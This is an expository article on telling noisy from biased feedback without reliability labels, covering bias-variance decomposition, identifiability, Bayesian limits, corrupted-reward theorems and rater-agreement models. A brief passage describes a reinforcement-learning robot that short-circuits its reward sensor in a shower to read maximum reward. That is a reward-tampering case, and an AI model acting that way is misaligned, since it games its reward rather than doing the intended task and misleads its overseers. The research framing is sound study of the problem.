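# Telling Noisy Feedback from Biased Feedback When Reliability Cannot Be Observed

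## Noise, bias and what a learner can see

In statistics and machine learning, a learner is any person or program that revises an estimate as information arrives, such as a shopper reading reviews, a laboratory calibrating a balance, or a training program adjusting a language model after each score. This information is called *feedback*, and it includes rewards, labels, ratings, measurements and reports. A *source* is the person, instrument or program that produces it. Feedback contains two kinds of error. *Noise* is error whose average is zero for the quantity the learner wants to estimate, so it averages out as feedback accumulates. *Bias* is error whose average is not zero, and it remains however much feedback the learner collects.

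Noisy and biased feedback would be easy to tell apart if every rating came with a *reliability label*, which is trustworthy outside information about how far to believe it. Learners mostly have to do without such labels. *Learning to Trust Experience* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes this formally by giving each item of experience a hidden number, which is 1 if the item reflects the world faithfully and 0 if it systematically misleads. The learner sees the item but never the number, and a single misleading item may look exactly like a rare but truthful one.

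Suppose a video game has a quality score of 6 on a ten-point scale, meaning that its buyers would give it an average rating of 6 if they all rated it honestly. The learner has no access to this score. It averages the ratings it receives and uses the result as its estimate.

### What averaging removes

Write q for the true quality. Each rating is then q + b + e, where b is the bias and e is noise, different for every rating, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of σ (the standard deviation being the usual measure of spread around an average). After n ratings the learner's estimate misses the truth by b + ē, where ē is the average of the n noise terms. Squaring the miss gives

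b² + 2bē + ē²

Now average this over all the batches of ratings the learner might have received. The middle term drops out, because ē is zero on average. The average of ē² is by definition the variance of the estimate. What remains is the standard decomposition:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

If the ratings are independent, the variance of their mean is σ²/n and its standard error is σ/√n. Eisenhart (1963), in *Realistic Evaluation of the Precision and Accuracy of Instrument Calibration Systems*, shows how slowly precision improves with more readings. Doubling the precision of a single reading takes four readings, and increasing it twelvefold takes 144.

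Suppose the ratings of the game run half a point high (b = 0.5) and scatter with a standard deviation of 2.

| Ratings averaged | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error | Its square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 | 2.06 |
| 100 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.0004 | 0.2504 | 0.50 |

The first hundred ratings cut the typical error by about three quarters, and the next 9,900 reduce it by another 0.04 of a point. Bias accounts for 6 percent of the mean squared error with one rating and practically all of it with 10,000, so the main source of a learner's error shifts from noise to bias as it gets more data.

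The word "independent" matters here. Eisenhart quotes the astronomer George Airy, who in 1861 described observations that agree well within each day but differ from day to day by more than chance would allow, as though each day had its own constant error. Such an error is bias to someone who has only one day's readings, but noise to someone who has readings from several hundred days, over which the daily errors scatter around zero. The classification therefore depends on what is repeated, so Eisenhart insists that anyone who quotes a precision should state which changes of observer, equipment and conditions the repetitions included.

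### Accuracy and precision

Metrology, the science of measurement, has its own names for these properties. The JCGM (2012), the international committee that standardises such terms, defines *precision* as agreement among repeated measurements and *trueness* as agreement between the average of infinitely many measurements and a reference value. *Accuracy* is the closeness of a measured value to the true one, and both kinds of error reduce it. Eisenhart describes accuracy as "closeness to the truth" and precision as only "closeness together". The committee reserves "bias" for an estimate of systematic error, but here, as in most of statistics, the word means the error itself.

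A learner can calculate from its own data how close together the ratings are. The spread of the ratings and their standard error are both calculated from the distances between the ratings and their average, without using the true quality, so adding one point to every rating changes neither figure. A small standard error is therefore good evidence that the source is consistent, but no evidence that it is correct.

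This can make the wrong source look better. Suppose one review site steadily rates the game a full point too high, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while another is right on average but erratic, with a standard deviation of 2. After 100 ratings from each, the steady site's average will be close to 7, with a standard error of 0.05 and a 95 percent interval of roughly 6.9 to 7.1. The unbiased site's average will be near 6, with an interval of about 5.6 to 6.4. The standard method weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, which is the best choice when neither is biased. Here it would give the steady site 94 percent of the weight, and the learner would estimate about 6.94.

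Eisenhart borrows the statistician R. B. Murphy's example of a marksman who puts all his shots in one small circle. The marksman is precise, but if his rifle is out of adjustment, the circle may be well away from the bull's-eye. Someone who could see the bullet holes but not the target would think he had shot well.

But bias is not always worse than noise. With a single rating, the steady site's mean squared error is 1.25 and the honest site's is 4, so the learner does better to trust the steady site. With four or more ratings, the honest site has the lower error. Eisenhart makes the same comparison with instruments, setting an unbiased process with a standard deviation of 2.5 units against one that reads two units high with a standard deviation of 0.72. For single readings he judges the biased process more accurate, since about a tenth of the unbiased process's readings miss by four units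 or more and practically none of the other's do. He illustrates how an unbiased process can still miss with a duck hunter who fires one swarm of shot ahead of the duck and one behind it, so that the average position is on the duck but neither swarm hits it. For averages of twelve readings, he judges the unbiased process more accurate.

Zhang and colleagues contrast a noisy world, which has high variance and no bias, with lying feedback, which has low variance and a bias. This is a useful description of the two extremes, but variance is a poor test for bias. A good thermometer has low variance and is accurate, and a careless, prejudiced reviewer may have both high variance and a bias.

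The same asymmetry arises when people train machines on human feedback. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work on systems that learn from human judgements, lists precision and unbiasedness as separate qualities of feedback. A designer can gauge precision by asking for a judgement of the same item several times and seeing how much the answers vary. Gauging bias requires a reference, such as a set of items whose correct scores are known, and there may be no such set where human feedback is the only source of reward. A guideline from NIST, the US standards institute, makes a stronger claim about measurement in general, that systematic error and its causes "cannot be completely known".

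### Biased with respect to what

Bias is the gap between a source's long-run average and the quantity the learner is meant to estimate. Choosing a different quantity changes the bias, even if the ratings stay the same.

The average review of the game is an unbiased estimate of what reviewers think, but it may be far from what all buyers think, because buyers choose whether to write a review. *Picky Eaters Make For Better Raters* (2024) separates two filters that act on online ratings. People with middling experiences tend not to report them, which pushes ratings towards the extremes, and people who expect to like a product are the ones who buy it, which pushes ratings up. *Social Learning with Limited Attention* (2024) builds the second filter into a model of shopping. Customers know part of their own taste in advance, and those with a stronger taste for the product are more likely to buy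 and review it, so the reviews run high even though they are honest. Even an accurate average over all buyers would be the wrong quantity for a shopper who would never have picked up the game unprompted, because buyers tend to have a stronger taste for it.

Even a physical measurement can have more than one candidate for the true value. Eisenhart asks what the true length of a gauge block is, a small metal block that workshops use as a standard of length. Its ends are not perfectly flat, so its length could be the distance between the highest points, between averaged planes, or between two ideal flat plates just touching the block. The right choice depends on what the block is for, and Eisenhart would have preferred the term "target value" to "true value". Human tastes pose a harder problem. Metz and colleagues note that aesthetic and other subjective judgements may have no true reward function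 to recover, in which case bias is undefined until someone chooses a target.

### Constant, case-dependent and self-inflicted bias

Often the learner only wants to know which of two options is better, and a *constant bias* cancels in any comparison. Suppose a second game has a quality of 5.5, and the source rates both games one point too high. The averages settle at 7 and 6.5, so the half-point gap and the ranking are both correct.

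Now suppose the source is fair to the first game and adds a point only to the second, perhaps because it has prettier graphics. The averages settle at 6 and 6.5, and the learner picks the worse game with growing confidence. The observed gap is the true gap plus the difference between the two biases, so the ranking is wrong when that difference favors the worse game and is larger than the true gap. This is *case-dependent bias*, and it is common. *Information Cascades and Online Rating Games* (2015), a simulation of diners who choose restaurants partly by their ratings, measures rating bias as average rating minus true quality and finds that restaurants of middling quality are overrated. Metz and colleagues cite a preference for longer or more expert-sounding answers among the biases known from language-model training. An evaluator with that preference ranks a long, poor answer above a short,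 correct one, and collecting more of the same evaluations will not fix the error.

In October 2019 Steam, a store for PC games, began asking players for a review after about three hours of play. *Ask More, Hear Less* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 21.6 million reviews of 315 games around that threshold. After the change, there were 4.25 times as many reviews just above the threshold as just below it, and the jump in the share of positive reviews at the threshold grew by 6.6 percentage points. More reviews mean less noise, but these came from a different mix of people, which also changed what the average was estimating.

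Whether such a shift changes how games rank depends on how it affects each game's odds of a positive review. Chen and colleagues prove that if the prompt multiplies every game's odds by the same factor, the games stay in the same order. Two games with 80 and 70 percent positive reviews have odds of 4 and 2.33. Multiplying both by 1.5 moves them to about 86 and 78 percent, closer together but in the same order. If the prompt instead doubles the odds for the second game and leaves the first alone, the second overtakes it, at 82 percent. A shift that looks uneven in percentage points may therefore be harmless if it changes all the odds by the same factor. On Steam, the ratings' agreement with professional critics changed little near the launch of the prompt and was lower by 2021–22.

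Steam's owner caused that shift by deciding to ask, so it is an example of *bias that depends on the learner's behaviour*. This bias can arise even when raters are fair. Suppose each rating of the game is equally likely to be 4 or 8, so the average is the correct value, 6. The learner drops any product whose first rating is 4, and otherwise collects one more rating and averages the two. Its final estimate is 4 half the time, 6 a quarter of the time and 8 a quarter of the time, which averages 5.5. The learner undervalues the game by half a point on average because it collects a second rating after a high first rating but never after a low one. The average error would stay the same if it applied this rule to a thousand more products of the same quality.

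In training, the people who give the feedback can also be part of the loop. Metz and colleagues report that human trainers adapt their judgements to the system's behaviour, so the same action may earn different scores early and late in training. Zhang and colleagues include this loop in their definition of the problem, in which beliefs shape actions and actions shape the next batch of data. A correction measured today may therefore be wrong after the learner has changed.

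### What "identifiable" means

More data reduces the effect of noise, but some questions stay open even with infinite data. Basse and Bojinov (2020), in *A general theory of identification*, describe this as the difference between "how" to learn from data and "what" anyone can learn from it. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if the distribution of the observations determines it. Equivalently, any two situations that the learner regards as possible and that differ in that quantity must produce different distributions of observations.

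Suppose the game's ratings average 7 in the long run, with a standard deviation of 2. Two worlds fit:

- Quality 6, and a source that rates one point too high.
- Quality 7, and a source with no bias.

Because the noise is the same in these worlds, they generate identical streams of ratings, and no number of ratings could tell them apart. A learner can identify the sum of quality and bias, which is 7, but not quality itself.

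Assumptions can change what is identifiable. If the learner knows from elsewhere that the bias is at most one point in either direction, quality must lie between 6 and 8, a range that Basse and Bojinov call the identification region. If it knows that two games share the same bias, it can identify the difference in their quality, but not the quality of either. If it assumes the bias is zero, quality is exactly 7, but that conclusion depends entirely on the assumption. As one example, Basse and Bojinov consider whether unrecorded outcomes are identifiable from recorded ones. On a review site, the unrecorded outcomes are the opinions of customers who left no review.

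Evidence about how far a learner can get without reliability labels comes from proofs, controlled experiments and cases outside the laboratory. The proofs begin by showing that a learner cannot detect bias from one stream of feedback alone. A proof holds wherever its assumptions hold, but it does not show how real sources behave. Controlled experiments provide some of that evidence. Researchers plant errors in a machine learner's rewards or in the advice they give to volunteers, and they can score the results because they know the right answers. In the cases outside the laboratory, people relied on feedback they could not check, and the truth became known later.

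## Proofs that one stream of feedback cannot reveal its own bias

A thermometer hangs in a sealed cold room that stays at one temperature. Write θ for the true temperature, b for the thermometer's bias and e for the noise. Each reading is

y = θ + b + e

As with the game's ratings, thermometer readings that scatter around 10 degrees could come from a room at 10 degrees with an unbiased thermometer or a room at 8 degrees with one that reads 2 degrees high. If the noise is the same in both cases, any sequence of readings is equally probable in both.

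No statistical test can distinguish the biased thermometer from the unbiased one. Suppose a rule uses the readings to return a verdict of "biased" or "unbiased", and gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time when the thermometer is unbiased. The biased thermometer's readings have the same distribution, so the rule detects the bias 5 percent of the time and misses it the other 95. A rule that returns "biased" more often misses less bias but raises the false alarm rate by the same amount. For any rule, the two error rates add up to 100 percent, which is no better than tossing a coin, however many readings are collected.

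Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, call such cases observationally equivalent. The learner can identify the sum θ + b, which is 10 in both rooms, but not θ or b separately.

### What prior beliefs add

A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over the unknowns, the prior, and updates it as data arrive. Suppose the learner's prior for the temperature is a normal distribution centred on 0 degrees with a standard deviation of 10, and its prior for the bias is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The two are independent. Unlimited readings reveal that θ + b = 10 and nothing more. The variance that remains for θ is

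(10² × 2²) / (10² + 2²) = 400 / 104 ≈ 3.85

and its square root is about 1.96 degrees. The learner's best estimate is 9.62 degrees, with a 95 percent interval from about 5.8 to 13.5. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the learner's uncertainty about the temperature is 4.74 degrees after one reading, 2.02 after a hundred and 1.96 after ten thousand, where it stays. Its uncertainty about the bias has meanwhile fallen from 2 degrees to 1.96, so all those readings have taught it almost nothing about the thermometer.

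The learner did learn a good deal about the temperature, but only because it trusted the thermometer to begin with. A second learner, with the standard deviations swapped, is fairly sure of the temperature and very unsure of the thermometer. From the same readings, it concludes that the room is at 0.38 degrees and that the thermometer reads 9.62 degrees too high. Both learners have applied Bayes' rule correctly and fit the data perfectly.

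This is a general property of Bayesian learning. Florens and Simoni explain that once the identified part of a model is known, data no longer revise beliefs about the rest. *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016) shows that, in the long run, belief concentrates on the region of values that fit the data, and the prior alone determines how belief spreads within that region.

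### Yes-or-no feedback

With yes-or-no feedback, errors take the form of flipped answers. Let p be the share of people who truly approve of something, and suppose each answer flips with probability f, whichever way it started. The share of recorded approvals is

q = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f, so p = (q − f) / (1 − 2f)

Suppose 60 percent of a very large number of recorded answers are approvals. Every row below fits that figure exactly.

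| Flip rate | True approval rate | Mirror-image flip rate | Mirror-image true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 100% | 40% |
| 10% | 62.5% | 90% | 37.5% |
| 20% | 66.7% | 80% | 33.3% |
| 30% | 75% | 70% | 25% |
| 40% | 100% | 60% | 0% |

If 60 percent of the recorded answers are approvals, the true approval rate that fits the record rises from 60 to 100 percent as the assumed flip rate rises from 0 to 40 percent. Flip rates from 60 to 100 percent fit true rates from 0 to 40 percent, because reversing every opinion and every answer leaves the record unchanged. A learner therefore cannot tell from the record whether most people approve or disapprove, unless it assumes that fewer than half the answers flip. The record does rule out true rates between 40 and 60 percent, because symmetric flips never leave the recorded share further from 50 percent than the true rate. The spread of the answers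 gives no further clue, since for independent yes-or-no answers it follows from their average.

Even that exclusion no longer holds if yes and no answers can flip at different rates. If half the people approve, and nine in ten approvers and three in ten disapprovers answer yes, then 60 percent of the recorded answers are again yes. Epidemiologists have this problem when they compare how often sick and healthy people were exposed to a hazard. *Interval Estimation for Messy Observational Data* (Gustafson and Greenland, 2009) describes a study with two observed exposure rates and four unknowns: the two true rates, the chance of detecting a real exposure and the chance of correctly recording its absence. The two observed rates cannot determine all four unknowns, however many people take part.

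Machine-learning researchers meet the same difficulty when they train a program on examples with unreliable labels. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* (2019) notes that if the chance of a wrong label can vary freely from one example to the next, different true labels combined with different error rates produce the same noisy labels. Its method assumes that the error rate depends only on the true class.

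Learning by imitation has the same problem. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) considers a program that copies an expert whose actions are sometimes recorded wrongly, at an unknown rate. Suppose one expert always takes the best action, but 30 percent of the recorded actions are replaced by draws from some other pattern of behaviour. A second expert follows that other pattern about 22 percent of the time and takes the best action otherwise, and only 10 percent of its recorded actions are replaced in the same way. The two records have the same distribution, so the program cannot tell which expert it is copying. If the first expert performs far better than the second, the program cannot guarantee good performance without a further assumption about the corruption or the feedback.

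### The no-free-lunch theorem for corrupt rewards

The learner so far has only observed. In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent also chooses actions and collects rewards. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, prove that being able to act is not enough to solve the problem. In their model, the agent moves between states, and each state s has a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1. The agent sees only C(s, R(s)), where C is a corruption function that may distort the reward differently in every state. In one of their examples, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then reads the maximum.

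They measure performance by *regret*, the difference between the true reward an agent earns and the most it could have earned had it known which world it was in. Worst-case regret is the largest regret across all the worlds the agent might face. They prove that if every reward function and every corruption function is possible, every strategy has at least half the worst-case regret of the worst strategy.

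The proof pairs each world with a twin in which the true rewards are reversed, so a state worth R(s) in the first world is worth 1 − R(s) in the twin. The twin's corruption function is C⁻(s, x) = C(s, 1 − x), which undoes the reversal and then distorts the reward as before. In the twin the agent therefore sees

C⁻(s, 1 − R(s)) = C(s, R(s))

This is exactly what the agent saw in the first world. Actions lead to the same states in both worlds, so every history of states and observed rewards has the same probability, and the agent behaves identically.

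Now count true rewards over t steps. Let G be the total the agent expects in the first world. Each step's reward in the twin is one minus its counterpart, so the total there is t − G. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any strategy could expect in the first world. The best possible total in the twin is then t − m, which goes to the strategy that did worst in the first world. The agent's regrets are

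first world: M − G

twin: (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m

The agent's regrets in the two worlds add up to M − m whatever it does, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the regret of the worst strategy in the first world. Choosing the pair of worlds that maximizes this difference gives the theorem, with its factor of one half.

Suppose the robot has 100 steps and sees a reward of 1 per step in the shower and 0 per step baking cakes. These rewards are either right or exactly backwards. If the robot spends 70 steps in the shower, its regret is 30 in the first case and 70 in the second. An even split gives a regret of 50 in both cases, and no strategy has a smaller worst case. The robot could achieve that by tossing a coin at every step and ignoring its rewards.

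Everitt and colleagues call this result unsurprising, since allowing every corruption function removes any connection between observed and true reward. The theorem does not apply to a designer who can rule out wholesale reversal, but a modest restriction may not be enough. Everitt and colleagues also construct worlds in which at most two states are corrupt, the agent can never get stuck, and high rewards are plentiful. In these worlds, a Bayesian agent that treats observed rewards only as evidence about true ones eventually settles on the state it believes to be best. Another of the permitted worlds has the same observed rewards, but that state has the lowest true reward and a different state has a reward of 1. With ten states at risk of corruption, the agent's average regret there approaches 0.9 per step, out of a possible 1. This too is a worst case, and the same agent may do well in the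 worlds it considers likely. Their remedies let an agent check a state's reward from elsewhere, but still need a limit on how much is corrupt.

Mistaking bias for noise can also lead a designer to spend money badly. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) works out how to divide a budget between the quality and quantity of reward annotations when their errors average to zero. If some noise remains at any price, the best plan under its bound is to buy the cheapest annotations and average over many runs. If the rewards are biased, averaging over more runs still reduces the variance, but it doesn't remove any bias in the estimated direction of improvement. If the cheapest annotators are also the most biased, a larger budget would only produce a more precise estimate of the wrong direction.

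A related proof in *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) concerns an AI system that infers what a person wants from the person's choices. The user repeatedly picks among options that succeed or fail. A biased user sees a success as a success with probability u and a failure as a success with probability v, so an option that truly succeeds with probability μ seems to succeed with probability uμ + v(1 − μ). Suppose two options succeed 20 and 60 percent of the time, and the user correctly sees every success but mistakes half the failures for successes. The options then seem to succeed 60 and 80 percent of the time. An unbiased user whose options really do succeed 60 and 80 percent of the time produces the same distribution of choices, provided both users start with the same beliefs and choose by the same rule. An observer who sees only the choices can therefore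 do no better than guess which user it is watching, no matter how many choices it sees.

This bias still leaves the better option looking better. If v is larger than u, however, the user comes to prefer the worse option and looks exactly like an unbiased user for whom that option is better. The proof covers only a fixed bias. For confirmation bias, where people discount evidence against what they already believe, Biechy and colleagues leave open whether observing the user is enough to reveal it.

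### Bayesian learners who never agree

Enough shared evidence can bring together two people who start with different opinions. Suppose one shopper gives a probability of 1/3 that a product is good rather than bad, and another gives 2/3. Both know that each review matches the truth with probability 70 percent. After five more positive reviews than negative ones, their probabilities are 97 and 99 percent, and with more reviews both approach certainty. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, sets out the classic theorem behind this, due to Joseph Doob, which assumes that the truth is identifiable from the evidence.

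Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, ask what happens when people are slightly unsure how accurate the evidence is. In a version of their example, the first shopper is 99 percent sure that reviews match the truth 69.5 to 70.5 percent of the time, and the second is 99 percent sure that they match it 71.5 to 72.5 percent of the time. Each assigns the remaining 1 percent to the possibility that the match rate is anywhere from 0 to 100 percent.

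Suppose 70 percent of reviews turn out positive in the long run. The first shopper expected this figure for a good product and becomes practically certain that it is good. The second expected 72 percent for a good product or 28 percent for a bad one. With unlimited reviews, 70 percent matches neither figure, which leaves only the 1 percent possibility, under which good and bad products are equally likely to get 70 percent positive reviews. The second shopper therefore concludes that the reviews are uninformative and returns to the original 2/3. If 72 percent of reviews are positive, the first shopper learns nothing. At most other frequencies, neither shopper learns anything, and both keep their original opinions. The final gap between their opinions is always about a third or more.

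Beforehand, each shopper is about 99 percent sure of learning the truth and even surer that the other will not. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that any model in which people are certain how to read the evidence can be changed in some way that adds very little doubt, however small the limit, and leaves them with a lasting disagreement.

The disagreement can take a long time to appear. If 70 of the first 100 reviews are positive, both shoppers are over 99 percent sure that the product is good, because 100 reviews are too few to distinguish a rate of 70 percent from 72. After 20,000 reviews with the same share of positives, the second shopper is back to about 67 percent. The shoppers' beliefs therefore converge at first, then diverge as reviews accumulate. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this middle period of near-agreement can be arbitrarily long if the doubts are small enough.

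Yet in the long run both shoppers predict that 70 percent of future reviews will be positive. Liang describes a theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins that people who agree on which events are possible will eventually make the same forecasts of future observations. Accurate forecasts of the feedback are therefore not evidence that someone understands what it measures.

Whether real disagreements work like this depends on how quickly the probability people give to a match rate falls as that rate gets further from the one they expect. Agreement survives small doubts if the probability falls exponentially or faster, as in a normal distribution, but not if it falls as a power of the distance. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that the slower decline arises naturally when people are unsure of their own model. They give the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme.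 Radioactive residue at three sites would be damning, but residue at every site in the country would suggest that something was wrong with the measurements.

### Finding out whether a source is informative at all

A weaker goal is to learn whether a source carries any information. In *Learning About Informativeness*, Huang (2026) considers a source that is either informative, so its signals depend on whether the state of the world is good or bad, or uninformative, so they don't. An observer who sees every signal always learns eventually which kind of source it is, provided the observer knows in advance how signals are distributed for an uninformative source and for an informative source in each state, and these distributions all differ.

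Suppose the informative source draws signals from one distribution when the state is good and from another when it is bad. A useless source might choose between those two distributions at random for every signal. A single signal would then not reveal which source it came from. Over many signals, the informative source keeps drawing from one distribution while the useless one switches between them, so the observer can tell the sources apart.

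Huang assumes that the distributions differ, which excludes the most troublesome case, a source that always draws from the "good" distribution, whatever the truth. Such a source looks exactly like an informative one in a good world. The theorem therefore shows how to expose a source that is useless in a recognisable way, but a consistently biased source may not be recognisable.

The task is harder for an observer who sees only what people do with the signals. In Huang's model, people act one after another, each guessing the state from a private signal and all earlier guesses. If the source is informative, they eventually all make the same correct guess. If it is uninformative but produces extreme signals often enough, someone always breaks the consensus, and the endless switching reveals that the source is uninformative. If an uninformative source rarely produces extreme signals, people can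 settle on a guess that says nothing about the state, and their agreement looks like agreement based on good information.

Suppose signals are normally distributed, with informative ones averaging +1 in the good state and −1 in the bad state, and uninformative ones averaging 0. The observer then learns whether the source is informative only if the uninformative signals have the larger variance. Huang simulated 1,000 runs with uninformative sources whose signals had either a larger or a smaller variance than informative ones. The observer's average belief that the source was informative fell to about 0.3 by the sixtieth person when the variance was larger, but levelled off near 0.48 after about twenty people when it was smaller. Even with the larger variance, learning requires that people initially consider both states equally likely. Otherwise they eventually make the same default guess whatever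 their signals, and the observer learns nothing more.

### What one stream still reveals

A learner can still get useful information from a single stream. The scatter of the thermometer's readings is the same in the 8-degree and 10-degree rooms, so the learner can measure the noise and work out how many readings to average to reduce it to an acceptable level. It can also detect changes in θ + b, which has risen by one degree if the average moves from 10 to 11. If the learner also knows that the room's temperature is stable, it can attribute the whole rise to drift in the thermometer, but it still does not know the size of the original bias.

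A limit on the error also narrows the true value to a range, as it did for the game. If at most a tenth of yes-or-no answers flip, recorded approval of 60 percent means that true approval is between 60 and 62.5 percent. The limit has to come from outside the stream, and if it is wrong, the range will be wrong too, with no warning.

Gustafson and Greenland tested how useful such assumptions are by simulating surveys of 500 people, in which some do not answer and may differ from those who do. They compared three ways of calculating a 95 percent interval for the share of the population with some trait. The first assumed that the people who did not answer were like the rest. The second allowed for any difference within fixed limits, wide enough that if half of those who answered had the trait, the share among the others could be anywhere from 12 to 88 percent. The third was Bayesian, with a prior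 spread evenly over the same range.

| Method | Average width | Contained the truth, limits correct | Contained the truth, limits too narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no difference | 11 points | 42% | 30% |
| Fixed limits | 33 points | 99% | 93% |
| Bayesian | 28 points | 95% | 80% |

In the last column, the true differences ranged 1.5 times as far as the limits allowed. The first method gives the narrowest interval, which misses the true value more than half the time. A larger survey would make it worse, since the interval would shrink around the wrong value. The other two methods do much better, but the Bayesian interval contains the true value only 80 percent of the time when its limits are too narrow. The researchers could not have detected this from the recorded answers, because the distribution of those answers does not depend on how the missing people differ. The average interval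 widths were the same in both columns for the same reason.

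## What comparing several sources can and cannot identify

Suppose two moderators at a review site each read the same 1,000 reviews and mark every one as genuine or fake. They disagree about 260 of them. In each of those cases exactly one moderator is wrong, so their error rates add up to at least 26 percent, and at least one of them is wrong 13 percent of the time or more. We can work this out without knowing which reviews are genuine. But the result doesn't show which moderator makes more mistakes, and both may be wrong about some of the 740 reviews they agree on. To estimate each rater's accuracy from disagreement, a learner needs a model of how the errors arise.

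### The Dawid–Skene model

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) introduced the standard model, to estimate how often each observer makes mistakes in compiling a patient's record when the true response is not available. In the model, every item has a hidden true class, and every observer has a table of probabilities for giving each answer to items of each class. The model also assumes that errors are independent given the truth, so among items of the same true class, one observer's mistake makes another's neither more nor less likely.

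Let πₖ be the share of items in class k, and θⱼ(k, y) the probability that rater j gives answer y to an item of that class. The probability of a particular set of answers from three raters is

Σₖ πₖ × θ₁(k, y₁) × θ₂(k, y₂) × θ₃(k, y₃)

The learner looks for the shares and error rates that make the observed answers most probable. Dawid and Skene find them with the EM algorithm, which starts from a guess at each item's class, such as the majority answer, and estimates how often each rater departs from it. The algorithm then uses those error rates to recalculate how likely each item is to belong to each class, giving more weight to the better raters. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle.

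In *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) apply the model to anaesthetists' ratings of patients' health. They note that the algorithm often settles on probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely believable. Their Bayesian version uses a weak prior that raters are right 60 percent of the time, with the weight of about eight imaginary ratings.

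### Three raters and no answer key

The simplest case needs no algorithm. Suppose half the reviews are genuine and each moderator is as likely to err on a genuine review as on a fake one. If "genuine" is scored as +1 and "fake" as −1, the labels of a moderator with accuracy a have a correlation of r = 2a − 1 with the truth, which is 1 for a perfect moderator and 0 for one who guesses at random.

Each label equals the truth multiplied by +1 if the moderator is right and by −1 if not. When two labels for the same review are multiplied together, the truth appears twice and drops out, since (+1)² and (−1)² are both 1. What remains is the product of the two moderators' right-or-wrong signs. If their errors are independent, its average is the product of the separate averages, so the correlation between two moderators' labels is

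c₁₂ = r₁ × r₂

A third moderator adds two more correlations, c₁₃ = r₁ × r₃ and c₂₃ = r₂ × r₃. Suppose the three pairs agree on 74, 66 and 62 percent of reviews, which gives correlations of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third leaves only the first moderator:

r₁² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64

So, without knowing any of the correct answers, the learner finds that r₁ is 0.8 and the first moderator is right 90 percent of the time. The same steps give 0.6 and 0.4 for the other two, or accuracies of 80 and 70 percent.

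Two moderators are too few to determine how accurate each one is. A correlation of 0.48 between them fits accuracies of 90 and 80 percent, but also 98 and 75, or 74 and 100. The first moderator's accuracy could be anything from 74 to 100 percent, and more reviews would only make the estimate of the correlation more precise.

Dropping the simplifying assumptions about balance does not change the number of raters needed. Two yes-or-no raters can produce four patterns of answers, and since the shares of the patterns add up to 100 percent, the learner observes only three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns: the share of genuine reviews and two error rates for each rater. With three raters, there are seven independent observed numbers and seven unknowns.

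Comparing the number of observed quantities with the number of unknowns is only a rough guide to whether a model has a unique solution. *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (Allman, Matias and Rhodes, 2009) cites a model with three hidden classes and four yes-or-no sources, which has 15 observed numbers and only 14 unknowns but still no unique solution. The paper relies instead on a theorem by Joseph Kruskal. It implies that if three sources err independently given the hidden class, and each source's answers differ enough from class to class, then only one set of class shares and error rates can produce the observed pattern of answers, apart from swapping the names of the classes.

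"Enough" is defined using a number m for each source, the largest such that, in any group of m classes, no class's distribution of answers is a weighted combination of the others'. For K classes, the three values of m must add up to at least 2K + 2. With two classes, the total must be 6 and no source can contribute more than 2, so all three raters must answer differently for genuine and fake reviews, at least on average. If the third moderator tosses a coin, c₁₃ and c₂₃ are both zero and the formula for r₁ becomes 0/0.

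Kruskal's condition is sufficient for identification. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022) show in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix* that if the labels for an item are independent, informative and subject to the same error rates, three labels are necessary and sufficient to recover those rates.

### Better or worse than chance

The equation r₁² = 0.64 has a second solution, r₁ = −0.8. If the three moderators had accuracies of 10, 20 and 30 percent, they would agree with one another exactly as often as if they had accuracies of 90, 80 and 70 percent. The same mirror image appeared with a single stream of yes-or-no answers, and adding raters does not remove it.

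Comparing the moderators does narrow the question to a choice between two possibilities. If only the third moderator were wrong more often than right, the other two would tend to agree with each other and disagree with the third. The learner could then see that one moderator points the opposite way from the other two, but not which side is right. It could tell if it assumed that most raters beat chance, or if it knew that one particular rater does.

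Nearly every method in this field contains such an assumption. Pullin and colleagues put it in their prior. *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2021) requires the correct label to be the most likely one for every class. This is often reasonable, but it is knowledge about reliability that the learner cannot get from the labels.

### When raters share an error

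The assumption of independence matters more and is harder to defend. Suppose none of the three moderators can recognise a fake, and they all treat detailed reviews as genuine and vague ones as fake. This proxy is right 75 percent of the time. The moderators apply it with varying care, so their labels match the proxy for 90, 80 and 70 percent of reviews, and their slips are unrelated to whether a review is genuine.

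The moderators' correlations with the proxy are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, so their correlations with one another are again 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The proxy's correlation with the truth is 0.5, so each moderator's correlation with the truth is half its correlation with the proxy.

| Moderator | Accuracy according to the formula | Real accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 70% |
| Second | 80% | 65% |
| Third | 70% | 60% |

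The formula correctly measures how well the moderators follow the proxy. All eight patterns of answers are as frequent as they would be if the moderators judged the truth directly, so no other analysis of the labels could distinguish the two situations.

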